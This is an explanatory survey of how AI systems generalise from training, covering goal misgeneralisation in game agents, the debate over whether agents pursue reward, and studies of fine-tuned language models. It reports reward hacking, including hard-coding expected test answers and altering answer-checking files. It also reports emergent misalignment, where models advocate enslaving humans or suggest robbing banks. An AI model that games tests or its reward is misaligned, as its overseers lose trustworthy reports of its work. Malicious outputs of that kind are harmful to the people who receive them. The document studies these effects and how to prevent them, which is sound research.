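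### A corridor with a coin

Suppose a corridor has ten squares, numbered from left to right, with a wall after square 10. An agent starts on square 5, and each run, or *episode*, ends with a reward of 1 when it reaches a coin on square 10. Three different agents would all earn this reward in five steps: one that heads for the coin, one that always goes right, and one that heads for the right-hand wall. We can't distinguish them by training them longer in the same corridor, but we can by changing the corridor. The table shows the square where each agent ends up.

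| Setting | Reach the coin | Go right | Reach the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin on square 10, as in training | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Coin on square 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Coin on square 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Coin on square 2, and agents can walk through the wall to square 20 | 2 | 20 | 10 |

When the coin is on square 7, all three agents run into it, so collecting a coin that lies on the way is weak evidence that an agent was heading for it.

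*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation *goal-environment ambiguity* and proves that training in an ambiguous environment may lead to *goal misgeneralisation*, where the agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for.

### CoinRun, mazes and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with neural networks trained on simple video games. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end.

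Such an agent may still collect many coins by accident. In a similar test, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in testing, and raising that share helped further. By contrast, networks trained on the CelebA portraits memorised the rare pictures of blond men and still misclassified new ones. A program generates CoinRun's levels, which makes the exceptions harder to memorise and may explain why so few of them had a large effect.

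The coin doesn't have to appear everywhere in training either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere. It was harder to stop the agent from relying on location in a maze game, where it played a mouse looking for cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained it with the cheese always in the upper right corner, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When they let the cheese appear in a larger region around the corner, the agent improved, but it still used location until the region was quite large.

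The CoinRun agent went to the end of the level, which it would do whether it had learned to go right or to head for the wall. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. They also examined the *critic*, a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to train the policy. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. Rewarding the agent for the coin had therefore produced a policy that goes right and a critic that assigns high value to the wall.

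Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill by comparing how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal and if it were following a fixed rule without one. In a small grid, a path to the goal's old location was several million times more probable if the agent was pursuing a goal. For an agent that had memorised one route and then got stuck, the probability that it was pursuing a goal was only 7 per cent. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and their prior probabilities, so it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

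In another game, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and it needed a key to open each one. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It sometimes even tried to collect the key icons displayed in a corner to show what it was carrying.

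Here, the two goals were not exactly equivalent on the training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that an agent that also values keys collects them a little too early when there are 3 keys and 10 chests, but still opens chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it earned a reward.

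The reward in this game was correct, and only the learned goal treated a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that designers can also make this mistake in the reward itself. In its example, an agent must pass through an undesirable state to reach a valuable one that it can visit only rarely. If the reward for the undesirable state is even a twentieth of the reward for the valuable one, the agent can get the most reward by staying in the undesirable state forever, which is the worst possible result by the designers' true standard.

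### Colour or shape?

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this with more than 1,000 agents and 10 million test episodes. They noticed that the game shrank its pictures before the agent saw them, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler maze with clearly visible objects. Most of their first 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. These agents had all trained on the same task with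 the same code, differing only in the random seed.

Computers store a picture in separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. An agent that uses the red channel can detect a yellow gem but not a green line, while one that uses the green channel can detect both and may choose the line for its shape. An apparent preference for colour or shape may therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of channel.

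To test this, the researchers trained another 100 agents on a black background. When these agents chose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly. The strength of an agent's preference for the green line explained 56 per cent of the variation in how often it chose a yellow gem over a red line, which supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unaccounted for. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests it also relied on shape.

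Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one combined high competence with a strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line. Someone who trained ten or twenty agents would probably not have seen this behaviour.

### Predicting the goal from the training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict such preferences. They trained agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some agents then went through a second stage with a different object. The study included 108 agents with basic training histories and 190 whose histories included a second, unrewarded object in the maze. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first.

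The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though they had never had to choose between these objects in training. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. Excluding near-ties, scores based on three quarters of an agent's choices correctly predicted its preference in 90 per cent of the remaining pairs.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, but this depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red objects. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second. If the two objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature.

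Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model of training. Each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training on an object raises its value towards a fixed level. If the object's features have learning strengths s₁ and s₂, the first feature receives

s₁ ÷ (s₁ + s₂)

of the increase, and the second receives the rest. This formula leaves out some smaller interactions between features. The fitted strengths are about 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for a diamond. If all values start at zero and the fixed level is 1, the results are:

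| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.34 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.66 |

In the third row, the red cross already has a value of 0.56 at the start of the second stage because it is red. Only 0.44 remains, and the cross shape gets two thirds of that. The shape ends up with less than half the value it would have had if the agent had trained on the red cross alone. Gradient starvation in supervised learning works in a similar way.

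The full model correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 87.7 per cent of cases, again not counting near-ties. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77.3 per cent. When the researchers left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object, these figures fell to 79.0 and 71.7 per cent. A version that used both stages but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, so in most cases what an agent had trained on mattered more than the order of the stages.

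Brown and Young fitted the model to the same agents that these percentages come from, but its error was almost as low on held-out training histories. Even when they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the choices of two-stage agents much better than chance. However, they used only one type of network and one algorithm, and trained each agent with a single seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found large differences between seeds, which suggests that such a model predicts the usual result of a training history better than it predicts an individual agent's goal.

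Brown and Young could not have made these predictions from the reward, because it was always 1 for an object with both features, whichever feature the agent ended up pursuing. They also needed to know how strongly the network learns each feature, which they estimated from the behaviour of other agents.

### How reward differs from labels

A label gives the right answer for an input even if the model would never have given that answer. A reward scores only what the agent did. Suppose an agent can choose action A, which earns 1, or action B, which earns 10, and that it chooses B with a probability p of 0.0001. Policy-gradient algorithms, which make rewarded actions more likely, push the policy towards B with an average strength of

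p(1 − p)(10 − 1) ≈ 0.0009.

If the agent had a label marking B as correct, cross-entropy would push towards B with a strength of 1 − p, which is almost 1 and more than a thousand times stronger than the push from the reward. With only the reward, the agent would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 episodes without trying B. If p were zero, the reward for B would never affect training.

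In supervised learning, designers determine the support by choosing the training inputs, but in reinforcement learning the policy helps determine it. If an agent in the corridor always goes right, putting a much more valuable coin on square 1 won't change its behaviour, because the agent never visits that square.

What an agent learns can therefore depend on how skilled it was when it collected its data. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes agents that earned rewards by chopping down trees. While they were unskilled, faster chopping always brought more reward, so they learned to chop as fast as possible. Once they were skilled enough, they cut down every tree and earned nothing for a long time before discovering a sustainable strategy.

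A reward is also less specific than a label. It may arrive only at the end of an episode, after hundreds of actions, and training then has to divide the credit among them. In the basic policy-gradient method, each action becomes more likely in proportion to the episode's reward. The reward can strengthen a computation inside the policy only if that computation helped produce those actions. If the agent in the corridor went right because it detected the wall, reaching the coin strengthens its wall detector.

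In algorithms with a critic, the reward can also influence the policy by training the critic's estimates. In Brown and Young's agents, the policy and the critic shared most of their layers, so training the critic could also change the features available to the policy. But a critic doesn't guarantee that the policy will use the intended feature, as CoinRun shows.

### Does the agent pursue reward itself?

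In the corridor, "get reward" is a fourth goal that fits the training results. To distinguish it from "reach the coin", we could stop giving reward for the coin and put a button on square 1 that gives reward instead. An agent that knows about the change will go to square 1 if it pursues reward and to square 10 if it pursues the coin.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. He argues that sufficiently capable agents won't necessarily become reward optimizers, although many people expected them to because training selects for high reward. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If an agent earns rewards for putting rubbish in a bin, these are probably computations for recognising rubbish and picking it up. Reward strengthens thoughts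 about reward only if the agent already has them and they influence its actions.

Turner also points out that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns a reward only by reaching a red object, training favours the goal "reach the red object" as much as the goal "get reward". Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people care more about other things.

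Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner objects that these proofs rely on conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying every action often enough. A capable agent that cares about clearing rubbish might even avoid the reward button if it foresees that pressing it would make it care about the button instead.

Turner still expects many capable agents to value reward to some extent. In 2023 he added a note that the essay concerns *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning through a model of the world. He also wrote in the essay that he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model.

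Critics reply that a policy's lower loss is a reason to expect gradient descent to find it. If an agent understands how its rewards work, it gets at least as much reward by choosing whatever will be rewarded as by doing the task, and more whenever the grader makes a mistake that the agent can exploit. Since graders do make mistakes, training should gradually favour policies that track the reward. Selection models of motivation develop this idea.

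Turner answers that this explains why such a policy would score well, but not how training would produce it. Trained agents often miss rewards they could have earned, because they never try the necessary actions. The experiments above support part of each side's argument. In CoinRun, a few levels where going right did not earn the reward were enough to change the goal, so a few exploitable mistakes by a grader might also be enough. But this can happen only if the agent sometimes exploits those mistakes in training. If reward and task always agree, a policy that tracks reward has no lower loss than one that pursues the task.

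Another objection concerns *model-based* agents, which use a model of the world to plan. AlphaZero, a program rewarded for winning at chess and Go, searches through possible continuations of a game and chooses moves that lead towards a win, even if they give up pieces. Turner replied that the search mostly relies on a learned estimate of how good a position is, which may differ from the reward. His critics answered that a deep enough search reaches the end of the game, where the actual result corrects errors in the estimate. The critics have the stronger case for a system that can search this far and has the rules of winning built in. Their objection matters less for the model-free agents that the essay was about.

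The debate changed when language models began to exploit flaws in their graders, a behaviour known as *reward hacking*. For example, a model asked to write a program may hard-code the answers that the tests expect. In a review posted under the essay, Olli Järviniemi counts such behaviour by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a real example of reward-seeking, though he is unsure how deep or strategic it will become.

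Turner disagreed in December 2025. He distinguished *specification gaming*, in which a model finds an unintended way to produce a high-scoring output, from trying to increase the reward for its own sake. He thought almost all the observed cases were specification gaming, which the essay had not been about. But he withdrew his earlier argument that agents would learn other goals before they knew anything about reward, because a language model already has the concept from pretraining, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

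This distinction is narrower than the essay's original definition, which depended only on an agent's choices. If faulty tests would reject a correct program, a model that reliably hard-coded the expected answers instead would be choosing reward over completing the task. But its goal could still be to pass the tests rather than to get reward, just as the goal of the agent in the corridor could be to reach the wall rather than the coin. To tell which goal the model has, we would need a case where passing the tests no longer earns reward and the model knows this.

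## What else does a language model learn from its fine-tuning examples?

To fine-tune a language model, developers use a fairly small set of prompts and responses. A response consists of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and every token is a label. The loss on a response y₁, y₂, … to a prompt x is

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

so training raises the probability of each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. People usually describe such a dataset by its subject, such as Python code or legal advice, but the subject can be a poor guide to how training will change the model's answers to other questions.

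### Insecure code and malicious answers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with responses that contained security flaws. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and advocated enslaving humans. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result and found the same effect when they trained models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, personal finance and car maintenance. They asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money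 quickly, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

The effect also occurs in models from developers other than OpenAI. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4 per cent after training on good advice. Each figure comes from 240 answers by a single trained model, so the differences between models mean little, but chance can't explain the gap between good and bad advice.

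Fine-tuning responses don't have to be harmful to cause emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, caused some, while training on popular tastes caused none.

Whether training on harmful responses makes a model misaligned can also depend on the prompts. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code, but with prompts that gave an innocent reason for requesting it, such as research or teaching, and the model did not become misaligned. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared the gradients (the directions in which training would move the weights) that the two datasets produce in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Gradients from the same dataset were often similar, while gradients from different datasets were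 often unrelated or opposed. However, Giordani centred the gradients before comparing them. If that means subtracting the average over both datasets, any two distinct groups would look opposed, so the safer conclusion is only that the gradients differ.

### Why the general rule wins

Every example in the insecure-code dataset is about code, so the rules "write bad code" and "behave badly" fit it equally well. The earlier 9-to-1 example from logistic regression shows how training might choose between them. Suppose the score for a bad response to a coding request is

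3g + n,

where g is the weight on a general tendency to behave badly and n is the weight on a tendency that applies only to code. If both weights start at zero, the general tendency again ends up contributing nine times as much to the score as the narrow one. On a question about something else, only the general tendency applies, but it still provides 90 per cent of the increase. The 3 is an arbitrary number that stands for how available the general tendency is after pretraining.

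Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation in terms of *personas*. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character reduces the loss by making the bad responses more likely, but that character also behaves badly elsewhere. Soligo, Turner and colleagues add that the general solution is more efficient, because it reaches a low loss with smaller weights, and more stable, because small changes to the weights raise its loss less.

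Wang and colleagues looked for such characters with a *sparse autoencoder*, which splits a model's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. One component responded to the speech of morally questionable characters. It became more active in every misaligned model they examined, and this increase perfectly separated misaligned models from the others. Adding the component to the activations of the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed it. The researchers also caused emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning. A reward is much less specific than a full response, so they take this as a sign that misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

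Vetter and colleagues found components with similar effects in open models. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one of them made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, more than any of their fine-tuning datasets did. Only a fifth of the components they picked as plausible candidates had such an effect, but randomly chosen ones almost never did. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the idea that these directions come from pretraining, because directions extracted from early checkpoints of a model still changed the behaviour of the finished version.

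Giordani offers a rival explanation: fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training, so its original behaviour returns. The misaligned Qwen model and the version before instruction training both gave a high probability to an answer about killing people, while the instruction-trained version did not. However, erosion can't explain a result from Wang and colleagues, who tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Supervised fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version.

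Both explanations may be partly right. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some components become less active in misaligned models, and that reactivating them can restore good behaviour. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful advice weakened components related to refusal, safety and the assistant's identity.

### Correct solutions that teach cheating

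In an experiment that Tan and colleagues cite, a model cheated more after training, even though every training response ended in an honest solution. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, coding problems and the tests its programs had to pass. One test in each problem was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially, which counted as cheating. The researchers used a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, to encourage the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this. It cheated 28 per cent of the time.

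The researchers sampled ten responses to each problem and selected honest ones, using another model to filter out cheating. They then checked the remaining responses by hand and caught two or three more cases, which left 146 examples. They deleted the prompt instruction that encouraged cheating and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples.

The fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, the fine-tuned model cheated less often than the original.

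This probably happened because the responses contained reasoning as well as programs. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent pointed out that a test was wrong. In one response, the model considered working around the incorrect tests before it wrote a correct program. Although the programs were correct, fine-tuning also uses the reasoning tokens as labels, and these made the model more likely to think about passing the tests even without the instruction. This fits the view, described earlier for rewards, that training strengthens whatever computations produced an output.

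Critics said that suspicious reasoning in the training data would make the rise in cheating less surprising. In a random sample of ten responses, two were clearly suspicious and one was borderline. Another objection is that the filter may have removed the problems where cheating comes naturally, leaving many examples in which the model talked about cheating only because it had no good way to do it. Sampling ten responses per problem reduces this effect, because even a problem where cheating comes naturally usually yields at least one honest response. Training on the programs without the reasoning would be a more informative test. If cheating still rose, the visible reasoning could not be the cause.

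The result also depended on the starting model. The same 146 examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often to begin with. The honest endings may have more effect than the reasoning on a model that already produces reasoning about cheating. In every model, though, training without the instruction led to more cheating than training with it.

Filtering by outcome can also fail because the outcome is only a proxy for solving the task. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used an arithmetic puzzle in which a model can either find the answer or alter the files that check its answer. They collected about 16,000 responses from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2 per cent of these had passed by cheating.

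Models fine-tuned on this data hardly ever cheated at first. But after Khalifa and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward passing the check, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated more than 96 per cent of the time. The same model did not learn to cheat when it was trained with reinforcement learning alone. A test straight after fine-tuning would therefore have missed what the examples had taught. Llama 3.1 8B, however, almost never cheated, even after both stages.

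### Numbers that transmit a preference

In the experiment with honest solutions, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the examples. The examples may have contained something that only this model would pick up. Cloud and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this kind of transfer, called *subliminal learning*, using data with no visible connection to the trait transferred.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers instruct a *teacher* model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers keep only the responses that consist entirely of numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a *student*, the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these responses. The student can become much more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

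Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain this with a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They compute the teacher's vector as

v = average of (activations with the cat instruction − activations with a neutral instruction).

Adding v to the original model has much the same effect as the instruction. It makes the model favour cats and slightly changes which numbers the model produces. A student can therefore predict the teacher's numbers better by learning a similar vector, which also makes the student favour cats.

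Two interventions support this account. When Blank and colleagues removed v from the teacher's activations while it generated the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. When they undid the change that fine-tuning had made along the student's own vector, more than half of the preference disappeared.

The account also explains why teacher and student usually need the same starting model. The effect of a "cat" vector on numbers is incidental and specific to one model's weights. When Blank and colleagues added OLMo's trait vectors to its own activations, OLMo became worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with the same traits, so learning those vectors would not have reduced its loss.

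The effect also depends heavily on the training method. Most of these experiments use *LoRA*, which keeps the original weights W₀ fixed and trains a small addition,

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where A and B are narrow matrices, α is a scaling constant, and the rank r limits how complex the addition can be. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, the effect disappeared. Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with LoRA, and only when they trained with Adam instead of plain gradient descent.

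The effect also depends on the system prompt. After one set of training runs, a Qwen model named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent without a system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9 per cent. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact of LoRA. However, Cloud and colleagues found their strongest and most consistent effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI does not disclose. LoRA is also common in commercial fine-tuning services, so an effect that occurs only with LoRA could still matter.

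### The same responses under a different prompt

In the cheating experiment, deleting an instruction to cheat from the training prompts made the model cheat more. In *inoculation prompting*, developers do the reverse by adding an instruction during training that asks for an unwanted behaviour. They then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits from these answers. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

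A likely explanation is that the instruction removes most of the pressure to change. Suppose the instruction raises the model's probability of starting an answer in Spanish from 0.01 to 0.99. The push towards Spanish from cross-entropy is 1 minus this probability, so it falls from 0.99 to 0.01, while the push towards capitals stays about the same. The model then only has to learn the part of the response that the prompt doesn't already make likely.

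The same method works against emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misalignment in models trained on insecure code, cheating on tasks or unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. An instruction about code that did not mention errors did not have this effect, so the meaning of the instruction matters. Tan and colleagues argue that the innocent requests for insecure code work the same way, because they give the model a reason for the flaws other than malice.

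In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a shortcut. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance were always rated 3 or 4, and all others were rated 0 to 2. The test reviews had the opposite pattern. Ordinary training reduced accuracy, but training with an instruction to rate reviews higher if they mentioned ambiance recovered most of the loss. An instruction about an unrelated concept worked much worse. The labels were the same each time, so the prompt determined how much the model relied on the shortcut.

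Inoculation doesn't erase the behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that other system prompts could still bring out misalignment in inoculated models. Small changes to the wording of the inoculation prompt can also matter. In an experiment on excessive agreement with users, Wichers and colleagues got much worse results when they replaced "Behave as if the above solution is correct" with "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Developers also need to know which behaviour to name, and the training data may not show them. Lists of numbers, for example, would give them no reason to mention cats.

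### Predicting the change before training

If a trait corresponds to a direction in the starting model's activations, researchers can check whether a dataset will push the model that way. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) call such directions *persona vectors*. To get one, they subtract the model's average activations on responses without a trait from those on responses with it. They then compare each training response with the one the model would have given by itself:

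predicted shift = average of (activations on training response − activations on own response) · v,

where v is the persona vector, scaled to length 1. If the training responses lie further along the vector for malice than the model's own responses do, the method predicts that training will make the model more malicious. The comparison matters because text that the model would have written anyway gives it little reason to change.

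Other methods also measure something in the starting model and use it to predict the result of training:

| Measured before training | Result it predicts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| How much a teacher's vector makes the model favour an animal (16 animals) | How often the student later names the animal | 0.75 |
| How strongly an instruction makes the model rate reviews by ambiance | How well the instruction inoculates | 0.90 |
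| How strongly an instruction makes it write toxic replies | How well the instruction inoculates | 0.69 |
| How strongly an instruction makes it agree with wrong answers | How well the instruction inoculates | 0.57 |
| How strongly an instruction makes it cheat on coding tests | How well the instruction inoculates | 0.57 |

The first row comes from Blank and colleagues and the others from Wichers and colleagues. These correlations are good enough to rule out some cases. No student acquired a preference for any of the four animals whose vectors had no effect on the original Qwen model. But the peacock vector had a strong effect, and the preference for peacocks appeared only when training lasted ten passes through the data instead of two. In another coding experiment, Wichers and colleagues used a base model that had not learned to follow instructions. No instruction made it cheat before training,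 so they could not predict which instructions would work.

All these predictions require the dataset, the starting model and a trait to look for. For the animals, Blank and colleagues also knew the teacher's instruction. Someone who received only the numbers could test a list of suspected traits by adding each trait's vector to the starting model and checking whether the numbers became easier to predict. Blank and colleagues used this measurement to explain why traits rarely transfer between different models, but not to screen unknown data.

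Developers can also look for early signs of misalignment after a short or partial training run. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad responses. In their tests, even mild misalignment appeared only when the mixture contained 25 per cent bad health advice or 75 per cent insecure code. The component for morally questionable characters was already clearly more active at 5 per cent, when the models still gave no misaligned answers. Checking this component gives developers an earlier warning than testing the model's answers, but they have to train the model first.

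Researchers can also search the data for content that activates harmful components. According to Vetter and colleagues, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning data is more likely to cause emergent misalignment if its components lie close to toxic ones in the model's activations, and used this finding to filter the data.

But fine-tuning on examples that strongly activate a model's components doesn't guarantee a change in its behavior. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the components behind misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on instructions and responses that a language model wrote from the same material did, even in other models. So the form of the examples or the wording of the model that wrote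 them must matter as well as their content.

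## Which traits does reward strengthen besides the rewarded behaviour?

A reward applies to a whole output, so it can also strengthen traits that nobody meant to reward. A *trait* is any measurable tendency in a model's outputs or activations, whether or not the reward refers to it. For example, if a model's correct answers tend to be longer than its wrong ones, rewarding correctness will usually make its answers longer. Similarly, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes only for tameness in 1959, spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails also appeared within a few generations.

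### The Price equation

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use George Price's 1970 equation for natural selection to describe how traits spread. Let p(a) be the probability of output a before a training step, and let s(a) be a score for how much of the trait the output has. The trait's level T is the average score. The step multiplies each output's probability by a weight ω(a), and the average weight is 1 because the new probabilities must still add up to 1.

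The step may also change the scores themselves, by Δs. The new level is then

T′ = Σ p(a) ω(a) [s(a) + Δs(a)] = E[ωs] + E[ωΔs],

where E is an average under the old probabilities. The old level was E[s], which equals E[ω]E[s] because E[ω] is 1. Subtracting it gives the Price equation:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs].

The first term, *selection*, is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to gain probability. The second, *transmission*, comes from changes in each output's trait score. It is zero for a trait measured from the text alone, since an answer that contains a compliment still contains it after the update. It can be nonzero for a trait measured in the activations, because the updated model may represent the same text differently.

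Suppose a model can give four answers to a question, and a training step that rewards only correctness makes each right answer 20 per cent more likely and each wrong one 20 per cent less likely.

| Answer | Probability before | Weight | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with a compliment | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| Right, no compliment | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Wrong, with a compliment | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
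| Wrong, no compliment | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

The share of answers with a compliment rises from 40 to 44 per cent. The covariance gives the same increase, since E[ωs] is 0.30 × 1.2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.44, and subtracting 1 × 0.40 leaves 0.04. If these steps continued until every answer was right, the share would level off at 60 per cent, which is the share of right answers that had a compliment at the start.

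When a step changes probabilities in proportion to how far each reward is from the average, as it does here, the selection term for a trait that is either present or absent becomes

ΔT = η T(1 − T)(r₁ − r₀),

where η is the size of the step, and r₁ and r₀ are the average rewards of outputs with and without the trait. In the example, η is 0.4, T is 0.4, r₁ is 0.75 and r₀ is 0.33, which again gives 0.04. A trait that no output has cannot spread, however well it would do, because T is then zero. Soubki and colleagues saw both effects in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible outputs for each. A hidden quality determined the reward, and the trait was only correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

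The Price equation is true by definition for any update. We can use it only after the step, when we know the weights, so Soubki and colleagues call it an accounting mechanism and don't offer it as a way to forecast a training run.

### Rewarded for arithmetic, trained to follow hints

In their main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on multiple-choice problems such as (36 + 22) × 6 with four options. Except in one condition, each prompt also contained a hint, such as "Another person suggested D". The researchers varied how often the hint was right, from 10 to 90 per cent. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The model gave eight responses to each question, and training strengthened those that scored above the group's average.

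They then tested the models on 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints. They measured how much more often a model chose a wrong option when the hint named it than when the hint named the other wrong option. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the other conditions (hints right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or no hints), changing the hint had almost no effect by the end of training.

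Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking*, because the reward strengthened a trait it did not refer to. Unlike the foxes' floppy ears, however, following hints helped the model earn the reward. Guessing among four options is right 25 per cent of the time, so copying a hint that is right half the time is better than guessing. The hint was therefore a shortcut like the ones in supervised learning. Calculating the answer would have earned more reward in every condition, but after 100 updates these models had learned the easier strategy. A larger model that could already do the arithmetic would have had less to gain from the hints.

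The Price equation estimates, summed over training, differed from the measured change by less than 0.033 in every condition. Because the equation is exact, this agreement shows that the researchers sampled enough responses to estimate its terms. It adds no evidence about why the models followed hints.

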